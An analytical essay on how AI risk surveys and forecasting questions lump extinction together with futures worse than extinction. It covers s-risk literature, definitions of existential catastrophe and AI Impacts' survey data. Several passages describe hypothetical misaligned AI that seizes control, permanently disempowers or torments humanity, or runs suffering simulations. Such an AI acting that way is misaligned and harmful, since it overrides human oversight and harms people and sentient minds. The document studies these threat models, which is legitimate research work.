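# How AI risk surveys and forecasting questions merge suffering outcomes with extinction

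## Extinction, survival and outcomes worse than extinction

Surveys and forecasting platforms regularly ask people how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster. Most of the questions are about either the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, or the chance of extinction alone. Neither form shows how much probability people give to futures worse than extinction, such as lasting suffering on a vast scale. Philosophers and AI risk researchers have written about such futures for more than twenty years, and some worry about them more than about extinction.

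Humanity is extinct at a given date if no humans are alive, and people can agree on whether that is the case even if they disagree about ethics. Whether an outcome is worse than extinction depends on the values of the person judging it. It is worse if that person ranks it below a future in which humanity has died out and nothing good or bad follows.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death, and argue that a civilisation could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction. Their toy calculus counts a mostly happy life as +1, never existing as 0, and a mostly unhappy life as −1. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is negative, and by this measure it would have been better if nobody had existed. The calculus is crude, and people who refuse to add up lives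 will draw the line somewhere else. But it shows why the number of people alive can't determine whether an outcome is better than extinction, since ten billion lives might add up to plus ten billion or minus ten billion.

### The four combinations

Two facts about the future can therefore vary separately: whether humans are still around, and whether what happens is better or worse than nothing.

| | Better than an empty future | Worse than an empty future |
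|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | People flourish, or at least live decent lives | A permanent regime or an AI keeps most people in misery |
| **Humans die out** | The machines that replace humanity create many minds with good lives | The machines that replace humanity create many minds that suffer |

The empty future lies on the line between the two columns, in the bottom row. Althaus and Gloor complain in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that discussions of the long-term future tend to consider only extinction, which is on that line, and utopia, which is in the top left cell.

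The bottom row is less familiar. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes a case that belongs in its left-hand cell. An AI with no feelings of its own takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates many other beings who live well. Greaves thinks this need not be a catastrophe.

The right-hand cell covers outcomes that combine extinction with vast suffering. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted, could gain control and humanity could die out. More resources help with almost any goal, so the AI would spread into space. Along the way, according to Althaus and Gloor, it might build worker robots, factories, and supercomputers that simulate past Earths for scientific purposes. If some of these systems can suffer, and their suffering helps the AI's goal even slightly, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid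 causing it.

An AI could cause suffering without malice, and even if no humans were alive. Sotala and Gloor note that pain guides animals' behaviour, and that it may be the simplest tool for doing so, since evolution arrived at it. An AI that builds subordinate agents might give them something similar, which the literature calls suffering subroutines. An AI could also commit what is known as mind crime by simulating people in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, putting them through various situations to study psychology, and then deleting them. In the talk *S-risks* (2017), Daniel uses the stock example of an AI that only wants to make paperclips. It might run sentient simulations to improve its paperclip science, or to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens who would interfere.

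These arguments depend on whether software can suffer. Daniel reports that most, though not all, current views in the philosophy of mind allow for this in principle. Sotala and Gloor expect suffering subroutines to be less common if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model. Althaus and Gloor admit that the same process could also produce happy minds by accident. No measured frequencies support the arguments, but they are enough to show that vast suffering could follow human extinction.

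### Where definitions of existential risk put the worst futures

The usual umbrella term is existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition using a grid that classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For a single person, terminal outcomes include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as well as death. The grid therefore grouped death with very bad survival from the start and had no level of intensity above terminal.

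Bostrom then sorts existential disasters into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into a technologically enhanced "posthuman" civilisation. A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a whimper is one that gradually loses whatever people value. Hellish survival would mostly count as a shriek. One of his examples of a shriek is a human mind, copied onto a computer, that outgrows everyone else and remakes the world to suit itself. He remarks in a parenthesis that such a world would at worst be "worse than worthless", but he classes it as a shriek because of the good it fails to contain.

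Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) renamed the classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination (a good start that later developments permanently ruin). In a flawed realization, humanity reaches the height of its technological powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", where "dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value can come about. The highest severity on the scale is now "crushing", which again covers both death and a permanent, drastic drop in quality of life. In a footnote, Bostrom grants that some theories of value recognise states much worse than nonexistence and that one could extend the scale to "hellish severity", but he does not explore that possibility.

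That is a reasonable choice in a paper about how much humanity stands to lose, but it groups futures slightly better than extinction with futures far worse than it. If the best feasible future is worth 100 and the empty future 0, extinction means a loss of 100. A dismal future worth 2 means a loss of 98, which is about the same, and Bostrom does describe the other classes as being of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. A future worth −1,000 means a loss of 1,100, but it would count as a flawed realization just like the one worth 2.

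Bostrom recognized that some existential catastrophes are worse than others. In the 2013 paper, he allows that some extinctions might be "relatively benign" on some theories of value, and that one existential catastrophe might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. The word "humanity" can also mislead readers, because Bostrom uses it for all Earth-originating intelligent life. He classifies the replacement of biological minds by unconscious machines as flawed realization, not extinction. He would presumably classify a world of suffering machines with no humans left the same way, although a forecaster counting people would call it extinction.

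Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a simpler scheme. It defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and says an existential catastrophe can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia. Hellish survival fits only under dystopia, but Ord describes dystopia as civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", which does not cover futures with negative value. Ord further divides dystopias by how many of the people living under them want them, rather than by how badly those people live. An EA Forum entry on the subject lists the three types as undesired, enforced and desired, depending on whether none, some or most of the people want the dystopia.

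Greaves rejects definitions based on extinction alone because they leave out cases such as a totalitarian regime taking permanent control of the world. Her alternative defines an existential catastrophe as any event roughly as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This sets a minimum badness but no maximum, so the category also covers outcomes far worse than extinction. As Greaves says, the definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad, which some ethical views deny.

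An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The exact definition varies between studies, so a percentage for "existential catastrophe" means little without the definition that respondents saw.

### Suffering risks and disempowerment

Althaus and Gloor object to Bostrom's definition because it "lumps together" vast suffering and extinction. They prefer to treat suffering risks, or s-risks, separately, as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". They judge significance relative to the future suffering that one should expect anyway and could do something about, so the threshold changes with the forecast. Sotala and Gloor instead use a fixed threshold of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Daniel adopts nearly the same words, and *Ethical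 analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) still uses the fixed version. The sufferers may be humans, animals or digital minds.

An s-risk is not necessarily worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This event is an s-risk by their definition, but many people would rank the resulting future far above an empty one because it has ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Knutsson confirms that such mixed futures generally count as s-risks. The subtitle of Daniel's talk calls s-risks "the worst existential risks", but Daniel qualifies this for a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, which some would accept as humanity's full potential.

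Conversely, someone might well think an outcome worse than extinction even if it involved far less suffering in total than Earth has already seen. An example is the small population Bostrom describes, barely surviving in misery in a wrecked ecosystem.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of suffering outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly. In a net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them across everyone who will ever live. By Sotala and Gloor's reckoning, only the pan-generational kind must be net negative over the whole of history. Respondents asked about s-risks would therefore give a different probability from respondents asked about futures worse than extinction.

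The other term used in questions about AI is permanent disempowerment, which means that humans survive but lose control over their future for good. It covers both cells of the table's top row, because people whom an AI keeps in comfort and people whom it keeps in misery are equally disempowered. The closest term in the older literature is Sotala and Gloor's "value extinction", where some form of humanity may survive while an AI runs the future by values that all present-day humans would find worthless. Unlike disempowerment, value extinction implies that the future has no value.

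### Three ways a question loses the distinction

A question that asks for the chance of something "extremely bad" merges extinction with anything worse. The respondent reports the sum of the two probabilities, and analysts cannot recover either one from that answer.

The question "Will humans go extinct by 2100?" is clear, but a respondent who gives a 3% chance to humans surviving in permanent misery has to count that 3% under "no", together with every good future. A future in which humans die out and digital minds suffer counts as "yes", together with a future in which nobody is left. The outcomes in the right-hand column of the table are therefore split between the two answers, and readers can't tell from either answer how likely respondents think those outcomes are.

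A question can also join extinction to a vague second outcome, as in "extinction or a similarly severe loss of control". One respondent might take the second outcome to include any future in which AI is in charge, even a pleasant one, while another might include only futures of great misery. They would then be giving probabilities for different events, so even the total is hard to interpret, and two answers of 10% would not show agreement.

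Asking the same person about both extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes only partly isolates suffering outcomes. Subtracting the first probability from the second leaves the probability of bad futures with survivors. That remainder combines futures that are merely dismal with those that involve extreme suffering, and it leaves out suffering that comes after extinction.

### Two people who both answer 10%

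Ana and Ben are both asked for the chance that AI leads to an extremely bad outcome, and both say 10%. Ana is counting only extinction, while Ben is counting a 7% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of something much worse. A table of survey results would show the same answer for both.

Suppose that extinction means an empty future with value 0, and that for both Ana and Ben the other 90% covers futures worth 100 on average. Ana's expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability) is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Ben's is 90 minus 3% of however bad the terrible future is.

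| Value of the terrible future | Ana's expected value | Ben's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 90 | 87 |
| −1,000 | 90 | 60 |
| −3,000 | 90 | 0 |
| −10,000 | 90 | −210 |

Setting the value of extinction at zero is only a convenience. Adding the same amount to every outcome's value would not change the gap between Ana and Ben, which depends only on how much worse the terrible future is than extinction.

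The first row suits a classical utilitarian, for whom, as Sotala and Gloor explain, a given number of miserable lives is as bad as the same number of happy lives is good. If the terrible future is as bad as the good one is good, Ben's expected value is only 3 points lower than Ana's, and someone could fairly say that the survey hasn't lost much. The lower rows require either a terrible future on a larger scale or a different view of suffering. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. At ten to one, a terrible future of the same size as the good one is worth −1,000, and a third of Ben's expected value is gone. At thirty to one, Ben should be indifferent between the future he expects and an empty one.

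The gap can also change which policies look good. Knutsson stresses that reducing one risk may raise another. Althaus and Gloor suggest disaster shelters as a possible case, because shelters make survival more likely but the society that rebuilds may have worse values and fiercer arms races. Suppose a measure cuts Ben's chance of extinction from 7% to 5%, with one of the two points going to good futures and the other to the terrible one. Ben's answer on "extremely bad" outcomes falls from 10% to 9%, and Ben's answer on extinction alone falls by two points, which looks even better. But the measure leaves Ben's expected value unchanged if the terrible future is worth −100, and lowers it from 60 to 51 if that future is worth −1,000.

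## The AI researcher survey that asks about "extremely bad" outcomes

The question Ana and Ben answered is close to one that AI researchers have been answering since 2012. The researchers are told to suppose that machines will one day do human work at least as well as people, and to divide 100% among five descriptions of what this will mean for humanity. People usually quote the median share given to the worst description, which is 5%.

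### From "existential catastrophe" to "human extinction"

The question first appeared in a poll that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. The poll defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to judge how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run.

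Respondents gave a probability to each of five options: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The online form showed the total in red unless it came to 100%. On average, respondents gave the worst option 18%.

This version explains "extremely bad" in brackets as "existential catastrophe". Anyone who knew Bostrom's definition of that term would count permanent stagnation and hellish survival as well as extinction. But the questionnaire defined only HLMI, so a respondent unfamiliar with "existential catastrophe" could easily have taken it to mean extinction.

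The groups answered very differently. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the worst option an average probability of 24%, and those from the philosophy conference gave it 18%. The most cited authors gave it 8% and the Greek researchers 6%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the first two groups were more likely to know Bostrom's vocabulary. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people read the option rather than what they expected to happen.

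In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the likely effects of advanced AI, gave a revised version to a larger and more uniform group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 replies from 1,634 authors at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, a response rate of 21%. The researchers made the earlier definition of HLMI more demanding by requiring unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They kept the five options but changed the last to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

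On paper, this made the option broader. Because "e.g." introduces an example, the option now covers any "extremely bad" outcome, even one that isn't an existential catastrophe. Five hundred years of AI-assisted tyranny would count, even if the tyranny finally collapsed and humanity's long-term potential survived. But the change probably also excluded some outcomes. If humanity lived on in comfort but never developed any further, Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe, while a respondent who judges badness by comparison with extinction might well call it "more or less neutral" or even "on balance good".

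Permanent mass misery falls under the worst option in both wordings, but neither mentions it. The old term came from a literature that counts survival in terrible conditions as a catastrophe, while the new example describes only a future without humans. The change may therefore have formally widened the option while narrowing what respondents thought of when they answered. The results don't show the size of any such effect, because the respondents and the definition of HLMI also changed.

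### The answers from 2012 to 2023

Three more surveys used the new example. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the one reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), mostly in the autumn of 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and 524 (20%) replied. They also recontacted the 352 people from 2016, and 84 replied. In all, 373 people answered the question about impact. The new respondents read a less demanding definition of HLMI, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

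AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used the 2016 definition again, contacted about 4,271 authors and received 738 replies (17%). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) expanded from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%), with 2,704 people answering the question about impact.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Statistic | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
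|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Mean | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | Median | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | Median | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Median | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Mean | 24% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Mean | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

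The drop in the last column from 18% to 5% between the first two rows is not a real fall, because one figure is a mean and the other a median. In 2022, the same respondents' answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. A quarter of respondents gave the worst option 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) plots every individual answer and shows that the share of people who gave it 50% or more grew from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Such high answers raise the mean without changing the median.

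The 2019 median of 2% is unusually low compared with the others, and the reason is unclear. AI Impacts warns against a direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The new definition could have affected the answers, since a machine that does 90% of paid tasks is less powerful than one that does everything and may seem less dangerous. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in overall optimism between people who read this easier definition and people who read the 2016 one.

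### A worst option with no floor

"Extremely bad" is the lowest answer option in the AI survey and has no lower limit, so it covers every outcome from its threshold down. An income survey has the same problem at the other end if its top answer is "over $200,000", because a well-paid surgeon and a billionaire tick the same box. A researcher who expects humanity to die out quietly and one who expects a thousand years of torture both put their probability on "extremely bad". The AI survey's top option, "extremely good", is open-ended too.

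This matters when someone turns the answers into a score. Zhang and colleagues calculated the expected value of HLMI in 2019 as 0.59, with "on balance good" as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0. They describe this as a net positive outlook, similar to the 0.52 from 2016. If the steps are even, "extremely bad" counts as −2, as far below neutral as "extremely good" is above it. A respondent who gives the worst option 2% then lowers their score by 0.04. If that person was thinking of something fifty times worse than −2, the same 2% ought to lower the score by 2, enough to turn an average respondent's score from positive to negative. The survey answers don't show which of these outcomes the respondent had in mind.

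The single example may also steer respondents. They are partway through a 15-minute survey, with five boxes to fill and one concrete outcome printed next to the last box. They might naturally estimate how likely extinction is and write that down. Someone who thinks of a worse outcome should still include it, but nothing on the page prompts them to think of one.

No one has measured how much the example "human extinction" affects answers, because all respondents to the AI Impacts surveys saw it. One result from 2023 suggests that examples don't always matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of the participants saw a definition of AI safety research with four examples, and the other half saw the same definition with a fifth example, about bias. The two halves gave almost identical answers on how much priority such research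 deserves. But adding a fifth example to a list of four is a much smaller change than replacing "human extinction" with "permanent mass suffering", or printing both.

The question also covers only the impact "on humanity". Under a literal reading, a respondent who expects people to live very well while AI companies run billions of suffering digital minds should answer "extremely good". Animal suffering doesn't count either. Bostrom tends to use "humanity" for all intelligent life that comes from Earth, which would include the digital minds, but few machine learning researchers would guess that meaning.

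The word "overall" excludes more suffering outcomes from the "extremely bad" category. A future in which a tenth of humanity lives in agony and the rest flourishes could be an s-risk if the population is large enough, but a respondent could still honestly rate it "on balance good".

### The three follow-up questions

AI Impacts saw that the meaning of "extremely bad" was uncertain and tried to pin it down. In 2022 it asked some respondents for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version asked for the chance that future AI advances cause this. Another asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version with a limit of 100 years, and each participant received one of the three at random. These are the 2023 results:

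| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In March 2023, AI Impacts explained that it asked the follow-up questions because readers might wonder whether the "extremely bad" option contained many scenarios "less bad than human extinction". The median answers to those questions were 5% and 10%, close to the 5% for the "extremely bad" option, so AI Impacts guessed that much of that option referred to disasters on the level of extinction.

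Grace and colleagues repeat the argument in the preprint on the 2023 survey. They write that the similar answers might suggest that most of the "extremely bad" probability came from extinction or similar disempowerment, rather than from other outcomes that "would have been less severe". In the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues draw the same tentative conclusion but contrast extinction and disempowerment with "other bad outcomes".

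The later phrase is better because it no longer implies that the other outcomes respondents had in mind were milder than extinction. But neither version mentions that some could have been worse. The check was designed to address the concern that 5% exaggerates the danger because it includes lesser harms, not the concern that 5% understates how bad the expected outcomes are.

### Do the numbers support the inference?

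The two medians the argument relies on are equal, but medians can be equal even when the answers to the two questions differ a lot. For example, if three respondents give the worst option 2%, 5% and 30%, and give extinction or disempowerment 1%, 5% and 10%, both medians are 5%. Yet their average probability for extremely bad outcomes of some other kind is 7%, nearly all of it from the third respondent. People also like round numbers, so two medians are quite likely to be 5% even when the underlying opinions differ.

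Means are better suited to this check, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the respondents' individual differences. If all respondents were consistent and thought extinction and permanent disempowerment were extremely bad, the mean for the worst option would be at least as high as the mean for the follow-up question. The difference between them would be the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment.

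In 2023 the subtraction gives 9 − 16.2 = −7.2 percentage points, because the part has nearly twice the probability of the whole that should contain it. A probability can't be negative, so this remainder can't be the probability of any set of outcomes.

The gap is too large for chance to explain. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the follow-up mean has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, less than a tenth of the gap. However, the two questions also differ in other ways.

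One difference is that the five-option question tells respondents to assume HLMI will exist. The follow-up questions don't, so respondents should also allow for the chance that HLMI never arrives. Normally this would make the follow-up answer lower, since a world without HLMI seems safer. It could only be higher if weaker AI were the greater danger, and the numbers needed for that are implausible. Suppose respondents see a 90% chance that HLMI will be built and, if it is, a 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the most that the worst option allows. That contributes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 percentage points. To reach 16.2%, the 10% of worlds without HLMI would have to end in extinction or disempowerment 81% of the time.

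The answer format is a more plausible cause. People answer one question by dividing 100% among five outcomes, four of which are not disasters, and the other by writing a single number. A person with no firm opinion may easily write 20% or 50% as a single number, but only 5% or 10% when they must also assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

Respondents may also disagree with the premise that disempowerment is extremely bad. Someone who expects AI to run the world kindly could report a 30% chance of permanent disempowerment and still classify those futures as "on balance good". The follow-up question is limited to "similarly" severe disempowerment, which should rule out the pleasant cases, but even AI safety specialists have interpreted "disempowerment" in more than one way.

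The answers to the follow-up questions are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, yet respondents gave it a higher mean probability (19.4%) than catastrophe from AI advances in general (16.2%). When the same thing happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it could be noise, or that people judge a vivid, specific story as more probable than a vague one (the representativeness heuristic). The pattern recurred in 2023 with more than four times as many answers, so noise is now the weaker explanation. If adding a single phrase can move the mean three percentage points in the wrong direction, we can infer very little about any leftover outcomes from a difference of a few points between two quite different questions.

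Changes over time also count against the inference. In 2022 the means were close, at 14% for the worst option and 15.7% for the general follow-up question. By 2023 the first had fallen to 9% and the second had risen to 16.2%. If both had mostly measured the same outcomes, they should have moved together. Only 149 people answered the follow-up in 2022, so that mean could easily be off by two points, but an error large enough to hide a five-point fall would be surprising. The order of the questions may have contributed. Half of the participants in 2023 rated a list of other AI risks before they reached the five options, which may have made them think of milder harms.

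Grace and colleagues have published the individual answers in anonymised form. Nearly every participant answered both the five-option question and one of the follow-ups, so it should be possible to count how many gave a higher number on the follow-up and check whether the others' answers leave a consistent remainder. This would show how much of the negative difference comes from a confused minority, but not how much probability anyone gives to mass suffering.

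### What consistent answers would still leave out

Ana and Ben show why. Suppose Ben's 3% for something much worse than extinction is for a future in which an AI keeps humanity in misery permanently. Ana and Ben would still both give 10% to "extremely bad" and 10% to "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", since people whom an AI keeps in misery have lost control of their future. Subtracting one answer from the other gives zero for each of them. Better data can't fix this, because both questions include the future of permanent misery.

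Going through the main kinds of terrible future one by one gives a similar result:

| Future | Part of "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | Part of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing follows | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die out and machines create minds that suffer | Yes, as extinction | Yes, as extinction |
| An AI keeps humanity in misery for good | Yes | Yes |
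| A human regime uses AI to keep most people in misery for good | Yes | Unclear, since a few humans stay in power |
| Humans flourish while vast numbers of digital minds suffer | No, if "humanity" means humans | No |

Only the human regime could leave a remainder, and only for respondents who don't count it as disempowerment of the species. The remainder would also include any temporary or lesser disaster that a respondent considers extremely bad. A positive remainder would therefore be hard to interpret, and a remainder of zero wouldn't show that respondents think worse-than-extinction outcomes are unlikely.

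AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, which looks back on the 2023 survey, lists as one of the most serious limitations that it is not entirely clear what sort of "extremely bad outcomes" the experts imagine. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and AI researchers in general often seem more worried about other things. AI Impacts concludes that literal extinction may make up a small share of these outcomes, and that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

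It adds that the distinction between extinction and similarly bad outcomes isn't important for many purposes. That seems right for deciding whether AI risk deserves attention at all, but it is less convincing for choosing between a policy that prevents extinction and one that prevents a future people would find worse than extinction.

### The list of eleven concerns

A different part of the 2023 survey might have picked up worries about suffering. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 participants eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. The following got "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

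- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%)

The other six were biased AI systems that make injustice worse, a powerful AI whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe, AI systems that have the wrong goals and reduce humans' role in decisions, automation that leaves most people economically powerless, automation that makes it hard to find meaning in life, and people spending less time with each other because they spend it with AI.

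None of the eleven scenarios is about mass suffering, and none mentions animals or digital minds. Authoritarian control comes closest, because an AI-backed dictatorship could make a whole population miserable, and many people would consider that worse than extinction if nobody could ever overthrow it. But most respondents probably thought of the kinds of surveillance and censorship that already exist. The scenario in which badly set goals lead to catastrophe doesn't specify what kind, so it could include mass suffering.

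Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't separate these, so high concern wouldn't have implied high probability. Participants could also add a scenario of their own, and 115 did. This was the only place in this part of the survey where they could bring up vast suffering directly.

### How AI Impacts defends the survey

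Critics of the survey have mostly raised a different objection: they suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that it wrote to every author it could reach at the chosen venues, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid participants $50 in 2023. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the follow-up had all been the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.

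The most persuasive evidence that activists aren't the source of the headline figure is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of all participants called the topic a particular interest. AI Impacts also doubts that people write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of a percent, despite an experiment in which answers fell sharply when the question asked for odds instead of percentages.

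The 15% response rate is normal for a mailing of this size, but it still leaves room for undetected bias. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, and notes that mailings to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The known imbalances look small. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and since they gave higher risk estimates, their underrepresentation would lower the overall estimate.

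The defence largely succeeds, and makes it hard to dismiss the 5% as the product of a few worried people. But a representative sample doesn't show what its members had in mind when they filled in an ambiguous box. Before each survey, AI Impacts has test respondents think aloud about what the questions mean to them. With little extra effort, it could also ask them what they count as "extremely bad", and whether anything on their list is worse than extinction.

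### The same wording at Harvard, and the missing 2024 results

The follow-up wording has since spread beyond the researcher surveys. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used it with an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. At the event, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him using counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked its own questions.

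Of about 180 people in the room, 89 filled in the survey both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They were also told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", a condition that was not in the AI researcher survey.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the participants raised their answers, 7% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them.

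These figures are far above the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, but they come from people who chose to spend an evening on a book about human extinction. Kestin and Soares name this self-selection as a likely cause of the difference, along with the added assumption, the ranges, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The lowest range, "under 5%", would also have been too coarse for AI researchers, many of whom gave answers in that range.

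The audience probably thought mainly of extinction, given the topic of the talk. But the wording also let them count futures with survivors, whether pleasant or horrible, so no one can tell which kind of future accounts for the extra six points. Kestin and Soares report the result as the probability of "existential risk", a broad term that the researcher survey had dropped ten years earlier and that didn't appear in the question their audience answered.

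AI Impacts ran its own survey for a fourth time in 2024. In June 2026 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", so the October 2023 answers were then the latest available from the series.

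## Surveys of AI safety specialists about disempowerment and lost value

Most machine learning researchers don't study human extinction, so they may well read "extremely bad" in different ways. People who work on AI risk might read it more consistently, since they know the vocabulary and some of them study s-risks. Surveys of them are rare, and AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only two, both published in 2021. The organisers of a conference on existential risk ran another in February 2026, and its respondents' comments show little agreement among specialists on what the question means.

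### What 59 specialists meant by "disempowerment"

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. The survey before the 2026 meeting asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

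In its follow-up questions, AI Impacts asked about disempowerment "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction. The summit question has no such condition, so respondents had to decide how bad disempowerment must be to count. It also doesn't mention AI. One respondent put most of their probability on knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so the 25% isn't purely an estimate of AI risk.

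The organisers published six comments on this question, and at least three readings of "disempowerment" appear in them:

- One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. On this reading, losing control counts whatever happens next.
- Another counted a future only if humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. If people deliberately handed the world to a successor species that kept many of their values, that wouldn't count, even with AIs in charge.
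- A third excluded any future in which human preferences, after reflection, still have a major influence, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around".

The third reading also affects the other half of the question. A forecaster counting people would call it extinction if present-day humans were gone and no biological humans had replaced them.

In one possible future, AIs run everything and humans live in comfort, with no say in what happens beyond their own neighbourhood. The first respondent would count this as disempowerment. The second respondent's answer would depend on whether the AIs kept human values, and the third's on whether human preferences still shaped what the AIs did. All three would presumably count a future in which AIs keep humanity in misery against its will. They therefore disagree about which pleasant futures belong in the total, while the worst futures go into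 the same total as extinction. None of the six printed comments mentions suffering, but the organisers chose which comments to print, and others may have mentioned it.

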